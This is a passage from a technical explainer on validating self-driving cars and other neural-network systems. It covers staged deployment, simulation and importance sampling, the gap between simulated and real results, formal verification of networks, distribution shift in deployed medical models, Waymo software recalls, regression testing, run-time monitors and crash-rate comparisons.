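If the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. For two failures, the possibilities are two false alarms, two missed detections or one of each. Recording the type is better but can be difficult. When a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened if it hadn't braked, so analysts have to reconstruct that from the recorded data. The method doesn't account for errors in this reconstruction.

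### Expanding in stages

Developers who can't prove that a car is safe enough for a lifetime of use may be able to show that it is for the next few months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this approach confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet operates first, and if it has no accidents, the assessor's confidence grows, which justifies a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed limit.

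A formula from Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper covers the simplest case. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that fatal crashes are so unlikely that the fleet will never have one, and has no idea about the failure rate otherwise. After k miles without a fatal crash, the chance of another m miles without one is at least

min over q of [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)^k],

where q is the chance of a fatal crash per mile if the optimistic belief is wrong. The worst q is somewhere in the middle. A very dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a fairly safe one probably won't crash in the next m miles.

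| Further distance, compared with the distance already driven | Highest risk of a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| The same | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |

Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started from near-ignorance, had to accept a 50% risk over an equal distance. The 90% initial confidence reduces this risk to 2.6%, but is a very strong belief to hold about a car that relies on neural networks. A single fatal crash would disprove that belief and reduce the guaranteed chance of future safety to zero.

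The formula measures risk by distance, so a growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. After a year of safe driving, the same number of cars would take another year to double the distance, but ten times as many would take about five weeks. Bishop and colleagues use this relationship to choose how quickly a fleet can grow. They expect the method to be easier to apply to a few automated metro trains or factory cranes than to millions of cars on public roads.

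The people who encounter the earliest vehicles face the most uncertainty. In the example, a risk of 2.6% after one million safe miles is spread over only the next million, so the rate could be as high as 2.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate of 1.09 deaths. After ten million safe miles, the highest possible rate is a quarter of the human rate. The total risk in the first stage can be small because the fleet is small, even if each mile may be more dangerous than with a human driver.

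Strigini (2025) gives a similar example with new aircraft. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% have one in every hundred, a passenger on a new model faces an accident risk of up to about one in 1,000. The risk falls as the model completes more safe flights. The numbers are invented, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment before operation was badly wrong.

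Early users of any new safety-critical system take this kind of risk, whether or not anyone calculates it. Staged deployment limits how many people are exposed before a serious problem is found. With self-driving cars, the developer gains most directly from the early miles, but some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians, who can't avoid a new car model the way an airline passenger can avoid a new aircraft for its first year. Putting safety drivers in the first cars reduces that risk, but the resulting record is then evidence about the car and its driver together.

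## Simulation and formal verification for untested conditions

Road testing is too slow to demonstrate very low failure rates, and it endangers people in the situations testers most need to see. Simulation lets testers run thousands of dangerous encounters without hurting anyone. Formal verification uses a network's weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including untested ones.

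### Searching a scenario for crashes

In scenario-based testing, engineers test a car in chosen traffic situations instead of accumulating mileage. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces the approach to the PEGASUS project, which described scenarios at four levels. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car". An abstract scenario expresses that sentence in a formal language. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

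Software can then search the ranges for values that cause trouble. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this for the hesitating pedestrian. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds. Each run received a score,

score = smallest distance between car and pedestrian − 2.5 metres,

measured from centre to centre, and a negative score counted as unsafe. The score also shows how close a safe run came to being unsafe, which helps testers pick borderline cases. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe, and they followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

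Some search methods train another vehicle to cause a crash with the car being tested. In *Dynasto* (2026), a program learns by trial and error to drive the other car on a two-lane highway and is rewarded for collisions. Ramming the tested car would be an easy way to get the reward but would show nothing about how well that car drives, so the reward favours plausible collisions, using a safe distance calculated from how hard both cars can brake.

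These searches are debug testing, so the 2% above is not an estimate of how often the car would fail in use.

### Oversampling danger and weighting it back

Importance sampling can turn a search for danger into an estimate of how often it occurs. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution q, in which dangerous events are common, instead of the natural distribution P. They then weight the results to correct for this, as when labelling extra images that a network is unsure about:

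estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of simulated encounters and F(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in encounter xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those encounters and in no others. The true rate is two crashes per million encounters. With natural traffic, testers would need about 50 million simulated encounters to see 100 crashes. If they make the vehicle ahead brake hard half the time, they need only about 10,000. They then weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again two per million.

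The method works well only if the testers have guessed correctly which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in every 100,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody suspected. The true crash rate is now about 12 per million. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 simulated encounters are ordinary, so there is a 95% chance that none of these ends in a crash, which leaves the estimate near two per million. If one does end in a crash, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to around 200 per million. The method is still right on average, but almost any single set of tests would give a badly wrong answer.

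Choosing q is hard when a scenario lasts many seconds and involves several vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most moments in ordinary driving are uneventful and add nothing useful to training, so the team removed them from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

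*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds on this approach. It estimates the natural distribution P from real-world driving data, then generates riskier traffic from q for both of its proposed safety tests. P is an operational profile, so any error in P carries over to the result.

### Comparing simulated and real results

The estimate also describes a simulated car, which may behave differently from the real one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't occur in reality. They reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 directly compared simulated and real results, but only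 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail results or how often a driver had to take over. Comparisons of sensor data and driving paths were much more common. These can help engineers improve a simulator, but they don't show whether a car would get the same pass/fail result in simulation as in reality.

Track tests with a full-size car and a dummy on a motorised platform checked the simulator's predictions for the hesitating pedestrian. The tests comprised 23 runs of seven cases, of which the simulation had classed two as unsafe, three as borderline safe and two as comfortably safe. Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs predicted to be safe were safe. With only 15 such runs, the true unsafe rate in cases predicted to be safe could plausibly be as high as about 28%.

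The simulator was useful for choosing what to test on the track, where setup alone took eight people half a day. It was less reliable for predicting individual runs. In one borderline case, the simulated car's closest distance to the pedestrian was 5.85 metres, while the real car's ranged from 1.94 to 6.36 metres across three attempts.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared matched runs of a small model car and its simulated copy. One version of the car steered with a neural network that used camera images. The other found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The team also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts simulated objects into its sensor data. These are the tests in which the results differed:

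| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Across the matched tests, the simulated car failed in 5 of 29 runs and the real one in 7 of 29. The simulator was wrong about every situation in which either car failed, although it would seem fairly accurate if only these totals were compared.

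Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the depth-sensor failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, neither the simulated nor the real car failed. The simulator also misrepresented the car's movement, making left turns about 45% too tight, but the sensor data affected the outcome more. Mixed reality is therefore a promising compromise, although the study used a model car in two indoor rooms, with only a few runs of each test.

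### Runs that do not repeat

Running the same simulation twice should give the same result, but often doesn't. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs with identical starting conditions in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Shin attributes such differences to rounding errors, the order in which the computer runs tasks, and how the underlying game engine is set up.

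A test is flaky if it can give different results when nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found a lower share, 1% to 5% depending on the definition of a failed test, and discarded the flaky cases.

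Flaky tests can make a useless repair look successful. If a scenario ends in a crash half the time, a developer who changes something irrelevant and reruns it once has a 50% chance of seeing it pass. Five passes in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that automatic test generation also relies on repeatable simulation. Repeating each run helps, but it doesn't measure how much outcomes vary on a real road, because the variation comes from the computer, not the traffic.

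The same test can also give different results in different simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining several simulators, without needing access to their code. A failure that appears in all of them is less likely to be a false alarm. However, the simulators may share an unrealistic simplification, and a real failure that only one of them reproduces could be dismissed.

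### Simulators that generate the world

Engineers build the models of roads, vehicles and sensors in conventional simulators. A generative world model is instead a neural network trained on recorded driving. It generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned movement. The driving software responds to the new images, and the cycle repeats.

Developers now use such models to test complete driving systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes feeding generated camera views to Xiaomi's driving software. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates images for seven cameras and responds to the car's movement frame by frame. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the tested planner chooses a new path every 0.53 seconds, while other road users follow their recorded paths. The traffic is therefore realistic only while the tested car drives much like the car that made the recording.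 If the tested car brakes earlier, the vehicle behind won't slow down to avoid it.

A world model learns mainly from sensible human driving, so it has little data on what happens after an unusual manoeuvre. But testers need reliable results precisely when the tested car makes one. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue for validating the world model before treating its results as safety evidence. They gave two publicly available models the same kinds of driving commands and used another network to identify the manoeuvres in the generated videos.

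| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane width | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed the commands better. At 50 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in 1.6 seconds and 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, distances too short for many tests. Some of the error came from the measuring network, which was off by an average of 0.77 metres even on real videos. Newer models may do better, but attractive images are poor evidence of that. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also found that models with convincing textures often violated physics, and that no model was best on every measure.

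Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. The lowest requires only plausible video. Higher levels require the model to respond to commands, stay within declared limits and let testers distinguish its failures from those of the driving software. At the highest level, testers must show that results in the generated world correlate with results in the real one. The experiment covered only the lower levels, so it doesn't establish that either model can predict which cars are safe.

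### Proving a bound for a whole set of inputs

However good the simulator, each run covers one set of conditions. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The small network used earlier to illustrate neuron coverage gives the answer b2 for the input (3, −1). Suppose an engineer wants to know whether it gives the same answer whenever u is between 2 and 4 and v is between −2 and 0. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries these ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

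| Neuron | Formula | Range of its total |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4u + v | 6 to 16 |
| a2 | −2v | 0 to 4 |
| a3 | v − u | −6 to −2, so its output is zero |
| b1 | 2a1 − 7a2 + a3 | −16 to 32 |
| b2 | 3a1 + 6a2 − 5a3 | 18 to 72 |
| b3 | −a1 + 4a2 + 9a3 | −16 to 10 |

The ranges for b1 and b2 overlap, so the calculation doesn't prove that b2 is always larger, although it is. The calculated lower limit of 18 for b2 combines the smallest a1, which requires v = −2, with the smallest a2, which requires v = 0, and no input meets both conditions.

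Smaller ranges reduce this kind of error. If the engineer divides the inputs into 16 squares with sides of 0.5 and repeats the calculation for each, the lower limit for b2 is above the upper limits for b1 and b3 in every square. This proves that the answer is b2 for every input in the original set.

Larger networks need more efficient methods, known as bound propagation. CROWN, for example, bounds each neuron above and below with linear formulas in the inputs, which preserves much of the connection between neurons such as a1 and a2. The range these methods calculate can be wider than the true one but never narrower. If the whole range is acceptable, the engineer has a proof. If it isn't, the network may be unsafe or the calculation may be too loose.

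The engineer also has to choose a set of inputs for which a proof would be useful. Researchers usually take a photograph and allow every pixel to change by a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set of this kind large enough to include the same scene at night would also include images that no camera could produce.

### A steering network between clear weather and fog

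Ghalan and colleagues used a much narrower set. In CARLA, they captured pairs of images from the same position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended each pair:

x(s) = clear image + s · (degraded image − clear image),

where the strength s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for the fully degraded one. The verifier has to consider only one unknown number for each position instead of thousands of separate pixels.

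Four networks learned to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 from a single front camera. Two were for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. In each pair, one network learned from clear conditions only and the other from all four conditions. The car drove at a constant 20 mph.

To decide how much steering error was acceptable, they started from the width of the lane. A car 2.164 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. If its steering is off by a small constant angle Δδ, in radians, it drifts sideways by approximately

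drift = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed (8.94 metres per second), T is how long the error lasts and L is the distance between the axles (3.005 metres). With T set to 1.85 seconds, the error that uses up the 0.668 metres is 0.84 degrees. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 60 mph it would be only about 0.09 degrees for the same T.

The verifier calculated how far blending could shift the steering from its value on the clear image at positions along the route. It divided the range of strengths into 16 pieces at each position to tighten the bounds. Ghalan and colleagues then averaged the shifts over the lap, and certified the network if no combination of strengths could push the average beyond the tolerance. They used an average because a later error in the opposite direction can cancel out a brief one. When they judged each network by its worst image instead,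 they rejected networks that drove well.

### Comparing the certificates with the driving

There were 16 cases, one for each combination of network and condition. Four certificates mean nothing, because they compare clear images with themselves and the shift is zero by definition. These are the other 12:

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
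| Highway, trained on all four | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear only | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, trained on all four | Stayed in lane, refused | Stayed in lane, refused | Stayed in lane, certified |

The certificates matched the driving results in 10 of the 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane. All six highway cases matched, but they are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds after seeing how much steering error made the highway laps fail. They kept that value for the arterial road, which makes it the fairer test, and four of its six cases matched.

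Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the arterial network trained only on clear images failed "between the test cases". In full fog, its average steering shift was 0.69 times the tolerance, so it would have passed a check of full fog alone. At a fog strength of 0.41, however, the shift reached 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, the shift was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60.

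However, the car drove only in full fog and full low sun, and it left its lane in both, even though the average shift at full strength was within the tolerance. A worse result at an intermediate strength can't explain those failures, but the averaging may. The tolerance is for an error lasting 1.85 seconds, while the average covers 133 positions about 1.6 seconds apart, so a large error on one bend could take the car out of its lane and barely change the average. The bounds also apply only to images from the captured positions, and once a car starts to drift, its camera views the road from a different position. Nobody has yet tested the network's driving at the intermediate strengths to see whether they are as dangerous as the calculation suggests.

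The two cases in which a network drove well but was refused a certificate have a clearer explanation. The arterial network trained on all four conditions stayed within the tolerance at every constant strength of fog or darkness. It exceeded the tolerance, by 18% in fog and 21% at night, only when the strength changed from one position to the next, always to the value that pushed the steering furthest in the same direction. A real car is unlikely to meet fog that varies this way every 14 metres. The same network received a certificate for low sun, where it strayed up to 2.19 feet from the lane centre, the maximum permitted, even though it had stayed closer to the centre in both conditions for which it was refused.

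Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. A tester can still find the worst average with 1,330 images, because the shifts at different positions add up and the worst strength can be found separately for each position. Bound propagation adds a guarantee for the strengths between those ten.

The guarantee applies to blended images, which may not look like real weather. Suppose full fog leaves 50% of the contrast of a nearby lane marking and 10% of the contrast of a distant one. Fog half as thick would leave about 71% and 32%. A blend with a strength of 0.59 matches the nearby marking but leaves 47% of the contrast of the distant one, so no single strength matches both. An even blend of day and night contains both sunlight and the glow of headlights, unlike a real image taken at dusk. Ghalan and colleagues tried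 a standard mathematical model of fog instead, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's fog. They left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random.

The study shows how to connect a mathematical bound to a car's position in its lane, but it covers four small networks in one simulator at low speed. The largest had about 102,000 neurons that needed bounding. Good driving on the arterial road was also hard to reproduce. The team trained another 16 networks on all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

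### How large a problem verifiers can solve

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verification tools on standard problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property to prove or disprove within a time limit. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two people built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

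The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, compared with 7.5 million in SMIRK's pedestrian detector. But size is only part of the difficulty. Some of the problems for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change, and in another set of problems, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition's object detector was simplified and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

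Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and many vision systems, are also harder to verify than some other designs because they contain operations that are difficult to bound. The competition's two transformer image classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. The task was to prove that each classifier's answer stayed the same when each pixel changed by no more than 1/255 of its full range.

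Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's CIFAR-10 networks classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs also start from images with known labels, so they show that a correct answer stays correct under small changes, not that the network recognises every pedestrian.

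Verifiers can themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and vibecheck gave none. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in a car. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the calculations. When an output is very close to the limit set by a property, the same network can satisfy that property on one computer and violate it on another. Engineers can allow for this by requiring a margin larger than the possible rounding error and by checking the version of the network that will run in the car.

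## Changes after validation and the record of deployed systems

Every validation result applies to one version of a network under one set of conditions. The formula for the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), Σ p(x) · e(x), has two parts, and either can change after validation. The frequencies p(x) change when the system's surroundings change or its owner moves it somewhere new. The errors e(x) change when developers update the network. They can also change while the network stays the same if the correct answer to an input changes, as when a new traffic law makes a previously correct manoeuvre wrong.

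### When the world changes

Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-records company Epic, scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a fairly simple statistical model, not a deep neural network (DNN), but a change in inputs affects both in the same way. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21% after COVID-19 patients began to arrive.

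The same model was now running on a different mix of patients. Severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. A hospital can count alerts to detect that something has changed, but staff have to check individual patients to find out whether the model still works.

### When the system moves

External validation means testing a model on data from a place that played no part in its development. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the same sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured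 0.63. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. At the alert level the team examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

Moving a model to a new hospital can also change how often its alerts are right, even if its error rates stay the same. The model detected a third of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis. In Michigan, where 7% of patients had sepsis, about one alert in eight was right. At the same error rates, in a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, about one alert in 26 would be right.

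Neural networks that read medical images can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the images from one and about 1% of those from the other. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) on images from a third. Ranking the first two institutions' images only by where they came from would have given an AUC of 0.861, and another network could tell the institutions apart almost perfectly.

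Later evidence suggests that some loss of performance is normal and that large losses are fairly common. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. On external data, 81% of them performed worse, and 24% dropped by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A trial in the place of use can also produce favourable results. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support for the radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard practice, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Because the trial studied radiologists using the software in one national programme, its results are directly useful to Swedish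 clinics but only a rough guide for clinics elsewhere.

### How much of the old record still counts

Discarding all the evidence from the old setting is wasteful if the new one is probably no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, proposed using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to count part of it. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

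The published result is that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. It depends on these assumptions:

- The car and its software stay the same.
- No failure occurs in either season.
- Before seeing the record, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios.
- The assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

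The last assumption matters most. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by noting that adverse scenarios, such as rain with poor visibility, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Choosing 90% on that basis is still a judgement, because summer could bring less rain but more cyclists, and the car might be worse with cyclists.

With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report that adding the 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. CBI is meant to give the lowest confidence that fits the assessor's beliefs, but a prior distribution that fits all the stated beliefs gives a lower figure:

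| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Belief before testing | Belief × chance of the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 62.1% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.2% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3.0% |

The confidence is then 62.1 / (62.1 + 8.2 + 3.0), or 84.7%. A similar calculation gives 82.7% for the 200 summer scenarios alone, and makes the winter record equivalent to about 160 summer scenarios. The published exchange rate therefore seems of the right order, but the confidence levels look too high unless the unpublished proof uses a further assumption.

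The table also shows why a longer winter record soon stops helping. Winter driving can expose a car that is bad in both seasons, but not one that is bad only in summer. With 200 summer scenarios and this prior, confidence never rises above about 86%, however long the car has driven in winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar levelling-off. They leave changes to the software itself for future work.

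### When developers update the software

An update can cause failures in situations that the old version handled well. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

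The cars already had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing, these features caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the car moved off. Waymo did not say in the filing whether a neural network was involved. The failure came from the new prediction method's effect on another part of the system, so a test of the method alone might well have shown an improvement.

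Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles the month before that software release, as NHTSA noted when it opened an investigation in October. Nearly all of those miles were driven with earlier software. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault over roughly two months, or about 0.7 per million miles. At that rate, a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had about an even chance of producing no citations. Simulating an encounter with a school bus could have revealed the fault much sooner, if the scenario included the circumstances that triggered it.

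Regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after a change, is the usual protection. With a conventional program, developers normally expect every test that passed before to pass again. A retrained network rarely meets that standard. Suppose testers run the old and new versions of a network on the same 10,000 images:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,600 | 100 |
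| Old version wrong | 150 | 150 |

The new version raises accuracy from 97.0% to 97.5% but fails on 100 images that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls these cases negative flips and proposes training methods to reduce them.

Only the images on which exactly one version is right help to show which version is better. The difference between the 150 repairs and the 100 negative flips, measured in standard errors, is

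(150 − 100) / √(150 + 100) ≈ 3.2,

so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Running both versions on the same images also saves labelling. Where they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so testers need to label only the few hundred images on which the answers differ. This is enough to compare the versions, but not to find out how often either one fails.

Comparing overall accuracy doesn't show whether the negative flips (cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong) matter. If 60 of 100 negative flips involve children, most developers would reject the update despite its higher accuracy. Testers can set a separate limit for each important group and keep a permanent set of test scenarios for rules the system must never break. They also need to know how many flips to expect by chance, which they can measure by retraining the old network on the same data.

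Developers who keep using a regression set to adjust the network can still use it to catch old failures that return, but they need fresh images to estimate the failure rate again.

### Monitors that watch for unfamiliar conditions

Developers can't test every change in advance, so many systems include a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether conditions still resemble those in validation. Some monitors compare measurements such as location, rainfall and speed with the declared limits of the system's operational design domain (ODD). Others look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. A third kind tracks averages over days or weeks, such as the rate of sepsis alerts, and can reveal changes too gradual to notice in any single input.

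The monitor in SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Its score is the reconstruction error,

score(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is one of the n pixel values and x̂ᵢ is its reconstructed value. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data, so a high error suggests an unfamiliar image. SMIRK rejects images whose score is above a threshold. As Borg and colleagues found, this removed most false alarms but increased missed pedestrians from 0.18% to 3.2% of images within 50 metres.

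Another common score is the network's confidence in its answer. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) improved on it with a method called ODIN. ODIN divides the network's raw outputs by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. It also alters each image slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, which usually has more effect on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. The test used a network trained on CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar photographs from another collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, plain confidence wrongly accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3%.

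That is a large improvement, but the same threshold rejects 5% of familiar images. At ten images a second, that means a false rejection every two seconds on average. A car can't brake each time, so its designers must either lower the score an image needs for acceptance or make the car wait for several rejections in a row. Lowering the score lets more unfamiliar inputs through, and waiting delays the response.

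A monitor can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of model to estimate how likely an image was, given the training data. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs, so a monitor that rejected only unlikely images would have accepted the house numbers.

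Monitors therefore need to be validated too, on the failures they are supposed to catch. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of inputs and its monitor rejects 5%. If the rejections are unrelated to the failures, the monitor catches only 5% of the failures, and the rate of uncaught failures falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%. If it catches 90% of the failures, the rate falls to 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures, testers need at least 29 failures, all caught by the monitor. At this failure rate, they would have to label about 29,000 representative inputs to find that many.

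Liang, Li and Srikant used some out-of-distribution images to choose the settings for their detector, ODIN, but testers can't collect a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs that a car will meet next year. A test with pictures of house numbers or clothing shows whether a monitor can detect those, but gives much weaker evidence about whether it will detect a new kind of vehicle or an unusual arrangement of traffic cones.

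A vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond unsafely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, filed in May 2026, Waymo described cars on faster roads that detected a flooded, possibly impassable lane but slowed down instead of stopping. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Restricting the ODD can reduce the danger within days, as long as the operator can predict the excluded weather.

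### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's fleet has the most thoroughly studied safety record of any driverless system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million of the fleet's driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

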